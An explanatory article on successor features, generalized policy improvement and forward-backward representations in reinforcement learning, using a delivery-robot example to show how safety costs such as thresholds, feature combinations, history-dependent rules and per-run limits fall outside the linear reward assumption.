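# Successor features, the linear reward assumption, and safety costs that do not fit it

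## How successor features reuse old policies on new rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to behave in ways that earn more of a numerical reward. It ordinarily learns one task at a time and has to learn again when the reward changes. With successor features, it can skip that relearning and immediately work out how well each of its old policies, or ways of behaving, would do on a new task, provided the new reward is a weighted sum of quantities that its designers fixed beforehand. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues at DeepMind developed the technique in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), building on Peter Dayan's successor representation (1993). The weighted-sum condition matters for safety because people who deploy such agents usually want limits as well as goals, and many limits do not have that form.

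### A robot, its features and its tasks

A Markov decision process can model a task such as a robot carrying parcels through an office building. The process has a set of states (where the robot is and whether it still holds the parcel), a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each transition between states. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy, written π, is a rule that picks an action in every state.

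The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the fourth step counts as 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the discounted total reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. A robot that has these action values can act well by choosing the action with the highest one.

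On every transition the robot records three features, each of them 1 if true and 0 if false: parcel delivered, high speed, person nearby. Together they form the feature vector φ. A task is a list of three task weights, w. If a delivery is worth 10, a step at high speed costs 1 and a step near a person costs 2, then w = (10, −1, −2), and the reward for any transition is

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′)·w,

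the sum of each feature times its weight. A delivery made beside a person earns 10 − 2 = 8. All the rewards that somebody could write in this way, by choosing w freely while φ stays fixed, make up the span of the features.

### Separating what happens from what it is worth

The rewards on the first three steps are r₁, r₂, r₃, and the feature vectors on those steps are φ₁, φ₂, φ₃. E denotes the average over everything that might happen when the robot starts with action a in state s and then follows π. The action value expands as follows.

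Q^π(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ] (the definition)

= E[ φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + … ] (every reward is a weighted sum)

= E[ (φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …)·w ] (w is the same on every step)

= E[ φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … ]·w (**linearity: w leaves the expectation**)

= ψ^π(s, a)·w

The fourth line uses the linear reward assumption. The average of a weighted sum equals the same weighted sum of the averages, so fixed weights can move outside the average. The part that stays inside does not depend on the task's weights, and its average, ψ^π(s, a), is the vector of successor features. For the robot, this vector contains the expected discounted counts of deliveries, fast steps, and steps near a person. The robot can learn all three before anyone chooses the reward weights.

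Learning them takes no new machinery, because successor features obey the same kind of recursion as ordinary values (a Bellman equation, in the field's vocabulary):

ψ^π(s, a) = E[ φ(s, a, s′) + γψ^π(s′, π(s′)) ].

The successor features ψ at the current step are the features of that step plus the discounted successor features of the state the robot reaches next. Barreto and colleagues point out that each feature acts as a reward, so in principle any method that learns values can also learn ψ. The weights w are even easier to learn. If they aren't given, the agent can estimate them by regression from a sample of transitions and their rewards.

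Suppose the robot starts at a depot. A hall with two stretches leads to a lobby with people in it, and the recipient's door is on the far side. The robot can drive each stretch fast, which takes one step and sets the high-speed feature to 1, or slowly, which takes two steps and leaves all features at 0. In the lobby, it can go straight across, delivering in one step with a person nearby, or take a service passage, delivering on the second step with nobody nearby. The run ends at delivery. Let γ = 0.9.

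The robot has already learned two source tasks. The first had weights (10, 0, 0), so only delivery mattered. Its best policy, the courier policy, drives fast twice and goes straight across. From the depot, its successor features are (0.81, 1.9, 0.81). The recursion gives the same answer. The first fast step contributes (0, 1, 0) and the successor features from halfway along the hall are (0.9, 1, 0.9), so the total is (0, 1, 0) + 0.9 × (0.9, 1, 0.9) = (0.81, 1.9, 0.81). The second source task had the weights (10, −1, −2) from above. Its best policy, the cautious policy, drives slowly twice and goes round. It delivers on the sixth step and has successor features of about (0.59, 0, 0).

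### Choosing among stored policies

The robot is then given a new task, the target task. The building's managers no longer mind speed, and they set the penalty for a step near a person at 1.5, so w = (10, 0, −1.5). The robot evaluates both policies without taking a step, by multiplying its stored successor features by the new weights. From the depot, the courier policy's value is 8.1 − 1.215, or about 6.89, and the cautious policy's is about 5.90.

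It could simply run the better of the two. Barreto and colleagues proposed something stronger, generalized policy improvement (GPI): at each state, choose the action with the highest value under any stored policy. In symbols,

π(s) ∈ argmax over a of [ max over i of ψ^πᵢ(s, a)·w ].

Each entry in the table is the value, on the new task, of taking the named action once and then following the named policy.

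| Place | Action | Then courier | Then cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | fast | 6.89 | 6.56 |
| Depot | slow | 6.20 | 5.90 |
| Halfway along the hall | fast | 7.65 | 8.10 |
| Halfway along the hall | slow | 6.89 | 7.29 |
| Lobby | straight across | 8.50 | 8.50 |
| Lobby | round | 9.00 | 9.00 |

At the depot, the highest entry is 6.89, under the courier policy, so the robot drives fast. Halfway along the hall, the highest entry is 8.10, under the cautious policy, and the robot drives fast again. In the lobby, it goes round. It delivers on the fourth step for a value of 7.29, higher than either stored policy achieves, by a route neither would have taken.

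That outcome is no accident of the numbers. Theorem 1 in Barreto and colleagues' paper covers any set of policies π₁, …, πₙ whose action values the agent knows to within an error of ε everywhere. The GPI policy π then satisfies

Q^π(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Q^πᵢ(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

for every state and action. With exact values (ε = 0), the new policy is at least as good as every stored one, from every starting point.

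In the exact case, suppose the robot takes some action, chooses its next action by GPI, and then collects the best value that any stored policy offers for that next action. GPI picks the action for which this value is highest, so the total is at least what any single stored policy would have earned after the same first action. The total never falls if the robot chooses by GPI for two steps before collecting, then three, and so on. In the limit, the robot always follows GPI, so GPI does at least as well as any stored policy.

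The theorem holds however the new reward relates to the old ones, as long as the old policies are evaluated under the new reward. The survey *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) adds the condition that the new w be a weighted sum of the training tasks' weights, but Barreto and colleagues' theorem contains no such condition. Successor features let the agent get the values with little computation. Without them, it would have to re-evaluate every old policy on each new task, and it might as well use that effort to learn the task from scratch.

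The error term can still be large. At γ = 0.9, the multiplier 2/(1 − γ) is 20, so if value estimates are off by 0.1, the robot could lose up to 2 points, about twice the difference between its two stored policies.

A policy can be no worse than those in the library and still not be good. In the robot's case, 7.29 happens to be the best that any policy can do, but Theorem 1 guaranteed only 6.89. A second theorem in the same paper bounds the loss relative to the best possible policy. The loss is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the sum of two terms. The first is ε, and the second is the length of the longest feature vector multiplied by the distance from the new w to the nearest source task's w. This suggests that an agent should do well on a task if it has solved a similar one. For the robot, the bound is 20 × 1.41 × 1.12, or about 32, even though the task is worth only 7.29 and the true loss is zero.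 The theorem is therefore much more useful for showing that similar source tasks help than for estimating the loss.

In Barreto and colleagues' experiments, the method did far better than the worst case. In one environment, which resembles the delivery robot's, an agent crosses four rooms, picking up objects of three classes on the way to a goal. The features record which class of object the agent is touching and whether it has reached the goal. The value of each class changes every 20,000 steps, giving 250 tasks in all. The agents with successor features earned more than twice the average return of a rival method that also reused old policies, and that rival earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. In a second environment, a simulated two-joint arm, the agent trained on 4 of 12 target positions and also improved on the other 8.

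Both experiments satisfy two assumptions stated in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026). The dynamics must stay fixed, because stored successor features become inaccurate when they change, and there must be a single decision maker. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski and Jonsson, 2026) relaxes the first assumption with a version of the GPI bound that weakens as the new dynamics diverge from the old and matches the usual guarantee when they are the same.

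### From a library of policies to zero-shot methods

*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two limitations of successor features with GPI. Someone has to define the features in advance and may leave out something important. For an arbitrary new reward, the method gives a policy no worse than the stored ones but provides no direct way to find an optimal one.

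Diana Borsa and colleagues addressed the second problem in 2019 with universal successor features. Instead of building a library of policies, the agent trains one function ψ(s, a, w) that takes the task weights as an input, together with a policy for each w that picks the action with the highest ψ(s, a, w)·w. Training draws the weights at random, so the agent practises on many invented tasks. When a real task arrives, the agent can use its w to select a policy immediately. This is a form of zero-shot reinforcement learning. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) describes zero-shot reinforcement learning as pre-training an agent with no information about future tasks, then producing a policy for any given reward without fine-tuning or planning. Researchers also call the resulting systems behavioural foundation models.

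The first problem, where the features come from, led to a more basic quantity called the successor measure. M^π(s, a, s⁺) is the expected discounted time that policy π spends in a future state s⁺ after taking action a in state s. For the robot, it is a map of the building that shows how much of the coming journey the robot can expect to spend in each spot. When reward depends only on the current state, the action value is the sum over all states of the successor measure times the reward. Replacing the reward with φ in this sum gives the successor features.

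A table with an entry for every pair of states is out of the question in a building of any size, let alone for a robot with continuous joints. The forward-backward representation (FB), which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier proposed in 2021, approximates the table by a product of two learned vectors:

M(s, a, s⁺) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s⁺) ρ(s⁺).

Here ρ(s⁺) is the share of the training data that falls in state s⁺, and z is a task vector that also selects the policy. Jeen (2024), in his thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, offers an intuition: F summarises the futures that lead out of a state and action, B summarises the routes that lead into a state, and a large product means that the one can reach the other. Put the product into the formula for the action value and the familiar structure reappears:

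Q(s, a) ≈ Σ F(s, a, z)·B(s⁺) ρ(s⁺) r(s⁺) = F(s, a, z)·E[ B(s⁺) r(s⁺) ] = F(s, a, z)·z.

F does not depend on the future states being summed over, so it can be moved outside the sum, leaving the average of B times the reward over the data. We set z equal to that average, so F replaces ψ and z replaces w. Because one training process produces both F and B, nobody has to write down features first.

Most other methods find the task vector by ordinary least squares. They choose the z that minimizes the average of (φ(s)·z − r(s))² over a sample of states and their rewards. FB's simple average is equivalent to least squares when the entries of B are uncorrelated and of unit size across the data, which FB training encourages with an extra loss term.

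Recent work has largely kept this linear reward model but changed a good deal about how these systems learn, mostly in how they learn features. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, still write reward as φ(s)·z and report that least squares is the most common way to infer z. TD-JEPA, from Marco Bagatella and colleagues, learns φ and its successor features together. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) gets competitive results with a simpler method, which trains a network to predict the next state in its own internal code and adds a penalty to keep the code from collapsing. *ABI* (2026) removes the separate policy network that most of these methods train alongside the representation. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) notes that others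 have applied the approach to humanoid robots.

The choice of representation affects the results. Tu and colleagues tested five representations on a benchmark in which a simulated four-legged "ant" must navigate a maze. They inferred the task by least squares each time. In a medium-sized maze, FB succeeded in 77.5% of attempts, TD-JEPA in 63.1%, and an older set of features based on the graph Laplacian in 48.1%. In a large maze, the figures were 52.4%, 50.7% and 7.6%. Tu and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to least squares, which can misjudge high-reward states that are rare in the data.

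If the new reward is a linear combination of the features, least squares recovers it exactly, and a perfectly trained model returns an optimal policy. Otherwise, part of the reward is left over that no choice of the task vector z can capture, and the guarantees loosen as that part grows.

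## What the linear assumption claims, and three ways a safety cost can fail it

The simplest way to give an agent a safety rule is to subtract a cost from its reward. If c is the cost of a transition and λ is the penalty weight, the agent maximises the expected discounted sum of r − λc. Successor features can handle this without changes if the cost is a weighted sum of the features, c = φ·w_c. The reward weights w_r and cost weights w_c then combine into a single set, w = w_r − λw_c. For the delivery robot, a reward of 10 per delivery and a cost of 1 per step near a person, with λ = 2, give w = (10, 0, 0) − 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (10, 0, −2).

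This recipe depends on three conditions, and a safety rule can break any one of them while satisfying the other two.

### Three conditions, and a rule that breaks each

The cost has to be Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current transition. Suppose a step near a person normally costs 2, but costs 10 from when the robot drives through the chemical store until it stops at a cleaning station. At each step, the cost is still a weighted sum of the features, but the weight on "person nearby" depends on where the robot has been. The robot's state includes only where it is now and whether it holds the parcel. In the derivation of ψ, the weights could move outside the expectation because they were the same on every step. Here they change, so the expected number of steps near people no longer determines the expected cost, which also depends on how many of those steps come after the chemical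 store and before a cleaning stop.

The one-step cost must also be a weighted sum of the features. Suppose a fast step near a person costs 6 and every other step costs 0. This cost is Markovian, but no weights on the features "high speed" and "person nearby" produce it. A fast step in an empty hall costs 0, so the weight on "high speed" must be 0. A slow step near a person costs 0, so the weight on "person nearby" must also be 0. A fast step near a person would then cost 0 rather than 6.

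Finally, the requirement has to concern the expected discounted sum of the safety cost, with a weight fixed in advance. Suppose the robot must never spend more than two steps near people on any run, and it already has a feature that counts these steps. Compare a policy that spends one step near a person on every run with a policy that spends ten on one run in ten and none on the rest. Without discounting, both average one step per run, so they incur the same expected penalty at any weight, but the second breaks the rule. With a fixed weight, a large enough reward can also outweigh the penalty for any violation.

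The table sorts some common kinds of safety rule by the condition they break.

| Kind of rule | Example for the robot | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Cost that starts at a threshold | With speed in metres per second as the feature, no cost up to 1 and a rising cost above it | Cost in the span |
| Cost of a combination | High speed and a person nearby | Cost in the span |
| Cap on expected total cost | At most one step near a person per delivery, on average | Expected sum at a fixed price |
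| Overall pattern of visits | Equal time on every floor | Expected sum at a fixed price |
| Limit on every run | Never more than two steps near people | Expected sum at a fixed price |
| Dependence on earlier events | Extra care after the chemical store | Markovian cost |
| Hazard that the features never recorded | Wet floors | Cost in the span |

A real rule can break several conditions at once. For example, "Never drive fast near a person", taken literally, depends on the combination of speed and distance to a person, and it must hold on every run.

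### The case that linearity costs nothing

In the paper that introduced successor features, Barreto and colleagues call the weighted-sum form "not restrictive" because they assume nothing about the features. If one of the features is the reward itself, a weight of 1 on that feature and 0 on the others gives the reward exactly. A designer can solve the robot's problem by adding a fourth feature that is 1 when a step is both fast and near a person.

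The same idea can cover all Markovian rewards at once. If every possible transition has its own feature, equal to 1 when that transition happens and 0 otherwise, then the weights are a list of rewards, one per transition, and ψ holds the expected discounted count of each transition. Barreto and colleagues add that no more features are needed than there are transitions with a non-zero reward. A rule about one doorway might therefore need only a few features.

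In *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018) made the first trick practical by using the rewards of a few base tasks as the features. Each entry of ψ is then an ordinary action value on one base task, which deep-learning methods can learn stably. A designer who already knows the safety cost could include it as a base task.

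The forward-backward representation (FB) supports the strongest version of the argument because it doesn't require anyone to choose features. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, proved that an exact FB representation gives an optimal policy for any bounded reward that depends on states and actions. In a finite world, an exact representation exists if the vectors F and B have more entries than there are state-action pairs. In a continuous world, long enough vectors can make the approximation arbitrarily close. If the representation is imperfect, the loss is at most proportional to the error in the successor measure.

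To reach a target while avoiding forbidden states, Touati and Ollivier set the task vector z to the vector B at the target minus λ times the sum of B over the forbidden states. They also show that designers can train B on just part of the state, such as the agent's position. The reward can then be any function of position, not just a weighted sum of coordinates. On this view, a model with enough capacity can handle thresholds and combinations without special treatment.

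### Why the features have to come first

All of this is mathematically correct, but for transfer the features must exist before anyone knows the target task, because the agent learns ψ for one fixed φ. Somebody can still add a new safety cost as a feature later, but the agent must then learn the expected sum of that feature under every stored policy.

Di Ventura and colleagues point out that a single reward always has a linear decomposition, with φ = r and w = 1. ψ is then just the action value of that reward, so the agent gains nothing it can reuse. The linear form is useful only when one set of features serves many tasks, which is also when the span condition can fail.

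In the original simulated-arm experiment, φ contained advance knowledge of the test tasks. Its features were the negative distances to all 12 target positions, including the 8 on which the agent never trained, so every test task was in the span before training began. The experiment is good evidence that policies transfer between tasks in the span, but it doesn't test what happens when a designer fails to anticipate a task.

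The number of features is the other practical limit. Di Ventura and colleagues use a grid world with 104 cells and 4 actions. One feature for every combination of cell, action and next cell would take 104 × 4 × 104 = 43,264 features. Only 416 of those transitions can occur, because each action in a given cell always leads to the same next cell. Even 416 is far more than the 4 features in Barreto and colleagues' four-room environment or the 12 for the arm. A robot with continuous position and speed has infinitely many possible transitions.

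FB doesn't need the hand-picked list, but its vectors are still limited in size. Touati and Ollivier used vectors with about 100 entries for navigation. They acknowledge that compressing a whole reward function into so few numbers loses information: "Any reward uncorrelated to B is treated as 0." Since z averages B times the reward, a penalty uncorrelated with every entry of B adds nothing to z, and the agent behaves as it would without the penalty. Raising λ doesn't help, because λ times zero is still zero. They also found that their agents kept the long-range structure of a task but blurred rewards locally. That may be harmless when the goal is to reach the right room, but it could shift the edge of a forbidden zone.

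*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that an exact FB representation of a finite world needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs, so at least 416 for the small grid. A continuous world needs infinitely many, more than any neural network can have. With fewer dimensions than required, the error in the predicted optimal values is arbitrarily large for some rewards.

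The error can be arbitrarily large only because the reward can be. If B has fewer dimensions than there are state-action pairs, some non-zero reward must average out to z = 0. The predicted value is then zero everywhere, so multiplying the reward by a million multiplies the error by a million. For rewards of a fixed size, the error is bounded. The safety problem is that the agent can completely miss a reward with z = 0, and the theory does not rule out a safety cost of this kind.

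Convergence can be an obstacle as well as capacity. In FB, the policies and the representation depend on each other, and Zheng and colleagues could not apply the standard proof of convergence to this loop. In small test problems, they found that FB could have trouble converging. Their simpler variant removes the loop by learning about one fixed policy. It converged with errors about 100,000 times smaller and improved average zero-shot performance by 24%, but it takes only one step of policy improvement, so even perfect training doesn't guarantee an optimal policy.

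Adding features would address only the span condition. With a feature for every transition, the agent can predict how often each transition will happen on average, but not the order of transitions or how their number varies from run to run. Touati and Ollivier's theorem likewise covers expected sums of rewards that depend on the current state and action. It does not cover the rule about the chemical store or the limit on every run, regardless of capacity.

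### How much a reward outside the span can cost

Designers can also accept an imperfect fit and ask how much it might cost them. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues supplied the standard answer. Let r be the true reward, with any penalties included, and let r̂ = φ·w be the reward in the span that the agent uses in its place. Let r_j be the reward of source task j. If π is the policy that generalized policy improvement (GPI) produces for r̂, then

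‖Q* − Q^π‖ ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × ( ‖r − r̂‖ + min over j of ‖r̂ − r_j‖ + ε ).

The left side is the most the agent can lose, from any state and first action, compared with the best policy for the true reward. The double bars mean the largest absolute difference anywhere, so each term is a worst case.

The term ‖r − r̂‖ is the size of the reward residual, the part of the true reward that the features cannot express. It is zero for every reward in the span. The other two terms also appear in the bound for tasks inside the span. One is the distance from r̂ to the nearest source task, measured here between rewards instead of weights. The other is the error ε in the agent's value estimates.

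The worst case over transitions matters even when the agent fits its weights by least squares. Least squares keeps the average error small over the data, but the policy decides which transitions the robot will meet. Suppose the designers fit the cost of fast steps near people to a log of 100 steps. In 33 of them the robot drove fast with nobody nearby, in 33 it was slow and near a person, in 33 it was neither fast nor near a person, and in 1 it was both. Least squares gives each of the two features a weight of about 0.17. The average error over the log is only 0.17, but the fitted cost of a fast step near a person is 0.34 instead of 6. From the depot, arriving one step sooner can be worth 0.81, so the robot can gain by speeding past people. The fit is worst on the steps the rule was meant to prevent, because they were rare in the log.

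The factor 2/(1 − γ) comes from adding up an error over time. If two rewards differ by at most δ on every transition, then any policy's values under the two rewards differ by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ). Di Ventura and colleagues' proof counts this error twice because the agent may underestimate the best policy's value by that much and overestimate the value of the policy it chooses by the same amount. At γ = 0.99, a common choice for longer tasks, the factor is 2/0.01 = 200.

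The robot example illustrates all three terms. Suppose the reward is 10 for a delivery and −6 for a fast step near a person. The weights with the smallest worst-case error are (10, −2, −2). Their predicted reward is off by 2 for a fast step in an empty hall, a slow step near a person, and a fast step near a person, so the residual is 2. The nearest source task has weights (10, −1, −2), which give rewards within 1 of these on every transition. With exact values, ε = 0, and at γ = 0.9 the bound is 20 × (2 + 1 + 0) = 60.

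The robot's actual loss is much smaller. The only people are in the lobby, which the courier policy crosses slowly, so that policy never breaks the rule and earns the full 8.1. But the fitted weights penalize speed in an empty hall and crossing the lobby slowly, so the robot follows the cautious policy instead. It earns about 5.9, a loss of about 2.2. The poor fit has made the robot too cautious here, while the fit to the lopsided log would have made it too reckless. The bound does not distinguish between these mistakes.

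### Graceful degradation or a hard limit?

Researchers have interpreted this inequality differently. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues conclude that performance should "degrade gracefully" as the true reward moves away from the span. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2021), in *Successor Feature Representations*, reproduce the same bound and conclude that successor features approximate the true values well only if the reward has a linear decomposition. Their example is a reward that peaks at a preferred value of a feature and falls away on both sides, as it would if the robot had to stay about a metre from the wall. A straight line cannot represent this peak. If the data spread evenly on either side of the preferred distance, the best line is level, so the fitted reward is the same at every distance. Their method learns how the features are distributed instead of only their expected sum.

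The inequality gives only an upper limit on the loss, so a large residual doesn't prove that the loss will be large. The robot's loss was 2.2, against a bound of 60. But the inequality guarantees a small loss only if the residual is tiny. At γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a loss below 1 point requires the three terms to total less than 0.005, or one two-thousandth of the reward for a delivery.

The experimental evidence leans towards graceful degradation, at least for ordinary rewards. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues trained an agent to pick up objects in a simulated 3D room, where each of four object types had its own reward. They then repeated the experiment with base tasks that could represent only rewards in which the third and fourth types had equal value, and tested the agent on tasks where those values differed. Transfer was worse in some cases, but the effect was generally not strong. However,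 they measured total reward per episode, and an agent can score well on that while regularly colliding with something it should avoid.

Adding features doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Di Ventura and colleagues divided their 104-cell grid into blocks, used one feature per block, and then made the blocks smaller. The error from the linear fit shrank and eventually vanished, since enough features can represent any reward on the cells. But with a fixed number of stored policies, the loss from not having a suitable policy grew, because those policies had to cover a larger space of tasks. The total error stayed roughly comparable across the methods they tested. FB had no separate error from a linear reward fit, but its limited dimensions caused errors in the successor measure.

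Barreto, Borsa and colleagues give a starker example of the same gap between representing a reward and acting well on it. If every base task has only negative rewards, the features still span the same set of rewards, but standing still is the best policy for every base task, so the agent has nothing useful to reuse when it is given a task with positive rewards. They leave open how to choose base tasks that give both good behaviour and good coverage.

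Relying on any bound of this kind is also a problem for safety, because Q adds deliveries and harms into a single score and the bound limits only that score. A guarantee that the robot loses at most 6 points would still allow one fast step past a person on every run.

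## Costs that start at a threshold or depend on features in combination

Even when a robot records every quantity that a safety rule mentions, a weighted sum of those quantities may misrepresent the rule. Examples include a speed limit and a rule against driving fast near people.

### Driving fast near a person

Let x be 1 when the delivery robot drives fast and y be 1 when a person is nearby, and let the cost of a step be their product, xy. Suppose the designers fit weights u and v to data in which the four combinations of x and y are equally common, so a shortage of dangerous steps can't be to blame for a bad fit. The squared errors over the four combinations add up to

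u² + v² + (1 − u − v)²,

which is smallest at u = v = 1/3.

| Step | True cost | Fitted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, nobody nearby | 0 | 0 |
| Fast, nobody nearby | 0 | 1/3 |
| Slow, person nearby | 0 | 1/3 |
| Fast, person nearby | 1 | 2/3 |

The robot now has a choice of two routes, each three steps long. In the back corridor, it drives fast the whole way and meets nobody. Through reception, it takes one fast step past a person and two slow steps alone. Ignoring discounting, the back corridor has a true cost of 0 and a fitted cost of 1, while reception has a true cost of 1 and a fitted cost of 2/3, so the robot goes through reception. Raising the penalty weight λ strengthens this preference, because it multiplies a gap in fitted cost that already favours the dangerous route.

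No other choice of weights fixes this. For one dangerous step to cost more than three harmless fast ones, u + v must exceed 3u, so v > 2u. For it to cost more than three slow steps near people, u + v must exceed 3v, so u > 2v. Adding these inequalities gives u + v > 2(u + v), which is possible only if u + v is negative, and then the robot earns a bonus for every dangerous step. A constant charge per step doesn't help either, since it adds the same amount to all routes of the same length.

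The largest gap between the true and fitted cost is 1/3. At γ = 0.99, this gap alone adds 2/(1 − 0.99) × 1/3, or about 67, to the bound for rewards outside the span. A robot that sped past somebody on every step forever would accumulate a discounted cost of 100, so a guarantee of 67 rules out very little.

### Driving over a speed limit

As an example of a threshold cost, suppose the only feature is speed in metres per second, each step lasts one second, and the cost of a step is the amount by which speed exceeds 1. A robot has to cross a 12-metre hall. At 1 metre per second, it takes 12 steps and the true cost is 0. At 2 metres per second, it takes 6 steps and the true cost is 6.

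With a weight of w on speed, the slow crossing's total penalty is 12 × w and the fast crossing's is 6 × 2w, so the two are equal. Speed multiplied by time is distance, so a linear penalty on speed is equivalent to a penalty on distance, whatever the weight. Discounting makes the slow crossing's penalty slightly smaller because more of it comes later, but that has nothing to do with the limit. The fast crossing also delivers sooner, which gives the robot a reason to speed, and the penalty does little to deter it.

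### Adding the missing features

Designers who know a rule before training can add its cost as one extra feature. For the first rule, that feature is the product xy. For the speed limit, it can be the excess speed, which is 0 up to 1 metre per second and rises from there, or an indicator that switches from 0 to 1 at the limit if every violation is equally bad.

*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) points out that the values and policies that successor features recover depend only on the span of the features, so it makes no difference whether the new feature is written as a product or as a set of indicators, one per combination. Three features x, y and xy can express any cost on the four combinations that is zero for a slow step alone, where x and y are both 0. Adding a constant feature removes that restriction.

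The number of combinations to cover grows quickly when the designers don't know which one will matter. With k yes-or-no features, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs and 2^k full combinations. The robot's three features give a manageable 3 pairs and 8 full combinations, but twenty features would give 190 pairs and 1,048,576 full combinations. Many combinations may never occur, and leaving them out can shrink the list a great deal, but the designers have to know in advance which ones they are.

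Thresholds raise the same difficulty, because a feature that measures speed above 1 metre per second cannot express a limit of 0.8. The designers could add a feature for each of ten candidate limits between 0 and 2 metres per second, and then impose any of these limits exactly, or several at once.

### Learning the distribution of the features

Reinke and Alameda-Pineda took a more systematic approach with Successor Feature Representations, their method for learning how the features are distributed. They define

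ξ^π(s, a, φ) = Σ γ^k P(φ_{t+k} = φ | s_t = s, a_t = a, π),

where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. For each possible feature vector φ, ξ is the expected discounted number of times that the agent will see exactly that vector. When the reward is any function R of the features, the action value is

Q^π(s, a) = Σ R(φ) ξ^π(s, a, φ),

with the sum taken over all feature vectors, or an integral in its place if the features are continuous.

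One policy for the robot spends half its steps driving fast past people and half driving slowly alone. A second policy spends half its steps driving fast alone and half driving slowly past people. Both are fast half the time and near people half the time, so they have the same successor features ψ, and any choice of weights gives them the same value. ξ has a separate entry for "fast and near a person", which is large for the first policy and zero for the second.

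The agent learns ξ much as it would learn an ordinary value. After a transition with features φ_t, it updates the entry for every feature vector φ:

ξ(s, a, φ) ← (1 − α) ξ(s, a, φ) + α [ 1(φ = φ_t) + γ ξ(s′, a′, φ) ].

Here α is the learning rate, 1(φ = φ_t) is 1 for the vector the agent has just seen and 0 for all others, and a′ is the action with the highest value in the next state s′ under the current task's reward. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda prove that the values converge to the optimal ones under the usual conditions for Q-learning, which include trying every action in every state infinitely often.

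GPI then works as before, with the new formula for Q, and the bound on its loss becomes

‖Q* − Q^π‖ ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × ( min over i of ‖R − R_i‖ + ε ).

R_i is the reward of source task i. Its distance from R is the average absolute difference between the two rewards over the features that an action might produce, at the state and action where this average is largest. The reward residual term drops out because there is no longer a linear fit.

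Replacing ψ with ξ lets the robot evaluate the dangerous route correctly, but it need not tighten the worst-case guarantee. Suppose the new task matches a source task except for a cost of 1 on fast steps near people. The distance between the rewards is then 1, and at γ = 0.99 the bound is 200. The linear fit gives the same bound, because its residual of 1/3 and the fitted reward's distance of 2/3 from the source task also add up to 1.

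For safety, a more important weakness of Reinke and Alameda-Pineda's theorem is that its error term ε weights the error in each stored ξ by the reward of the task on which the agent learned it. The courier policy came from a task that rewarded only deliveries, so its entry for fast steps near people could be badly wrong and ε would still be zero. To use the bound on a task that penalises those steps, a designer needs the estimates to be accurate under the new reward, as Barreto and colleagues' original theorem required. The update rule trains every entry, so the entries may well be accurate in practice, but Reinke and Alameda-Pineda's theorem doesn't prove that they are.

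### What the experiments compared

The first of Reinke and Alameda-Pineda's two main experiments adapts the four-room environment from the original successor-features work. The environment contains 12 objects, each orange or blue and either a box or a triangle. Five yes-or-no features record an object's colour and shape when the agent picks it up, and whether the agent has reached the goal. The agent worked through 300 tasks in sequence, with 20,000 steps on each, and the researchers averaged the results over 10 runs.

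In one set of tasks, the reward for an object was a weighted sum of its features. In the other, each of the four kinds of object had its own random reward between −1 and 1. An orange box could therefore have a negative reward while orange triangles and blue boxes had positive ones, the same structure as the fast-and-near rule. Before each task began, the researchers gave ordinary successor features the best linear fit they could find.

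The new method earned more reward in both sets. To test how much the linear fit mattered, Reinke and Alameda-Pineda sorted reward functions into seven levels by how badly a linear model fitted them, then trained the agents on 300 tasks at each level. The two methods earned similar amounts at the lowest level (mean error about 0.125), but successor features earned less than half as much as the new method at the highest (mean error about 1.625).

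The error of 1.625 is probably a total over the kinds of object, or about 0.4 for each, because with rewards between −1 and 1 the best linear fit here leaves an average error of at most 1 per kind. The trend across the levels doesn't depend on this, but a designer shouldn't use 1.625 as a threshold for the residual in another problem.

A simpler fix would be to give successor features one more feature, equal to 1 for an orange box and 0 otherwise, which would make every reward in the experiment linear. Only six feature vectors can occur in this environment (one for each kind of object, one for reaching the goal and one for an ordinary step), so ξ has six entries per action, while ψ has five. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda tested successor features with the original five features and with features learned from data, but not with this addition. They prove that for discrete features their method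 is equivalent to successor features with one indicator per feature vector, so both fixes amount to using indicator features to make the reward linear.

The method that learns ξ learned better than the one that learns ψ even when the rewards were linear and the two should have computed identical values. The paper suggests that ξ may be easier for a function approximator to learn than ψ. That could also explain part of the advantage on the non-linear tasks.

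In the second experiment, an agent drove a simulated car around a square with three markers. Its features were the distances to the markers, and the reward peaked at one or two preferred distances from each. There were 40 tasks of 1,000 episodes each. The new method performed best. Because the linear fit was bad, successor features did worse than ordinary Q-learning, which learned each task from scratch. Both experiments measured how much reward the agent collected, not how often it broke a rule.

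### What the continuous version leaves out

The car's features are continuous, so ξ cannot have an entry for every feature vector. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda divided each feature's range into 11 bins and learned a separate set of entries for each feature. If a value falls between two bin centres, the method splits it between them in proportion to how close it is to each.

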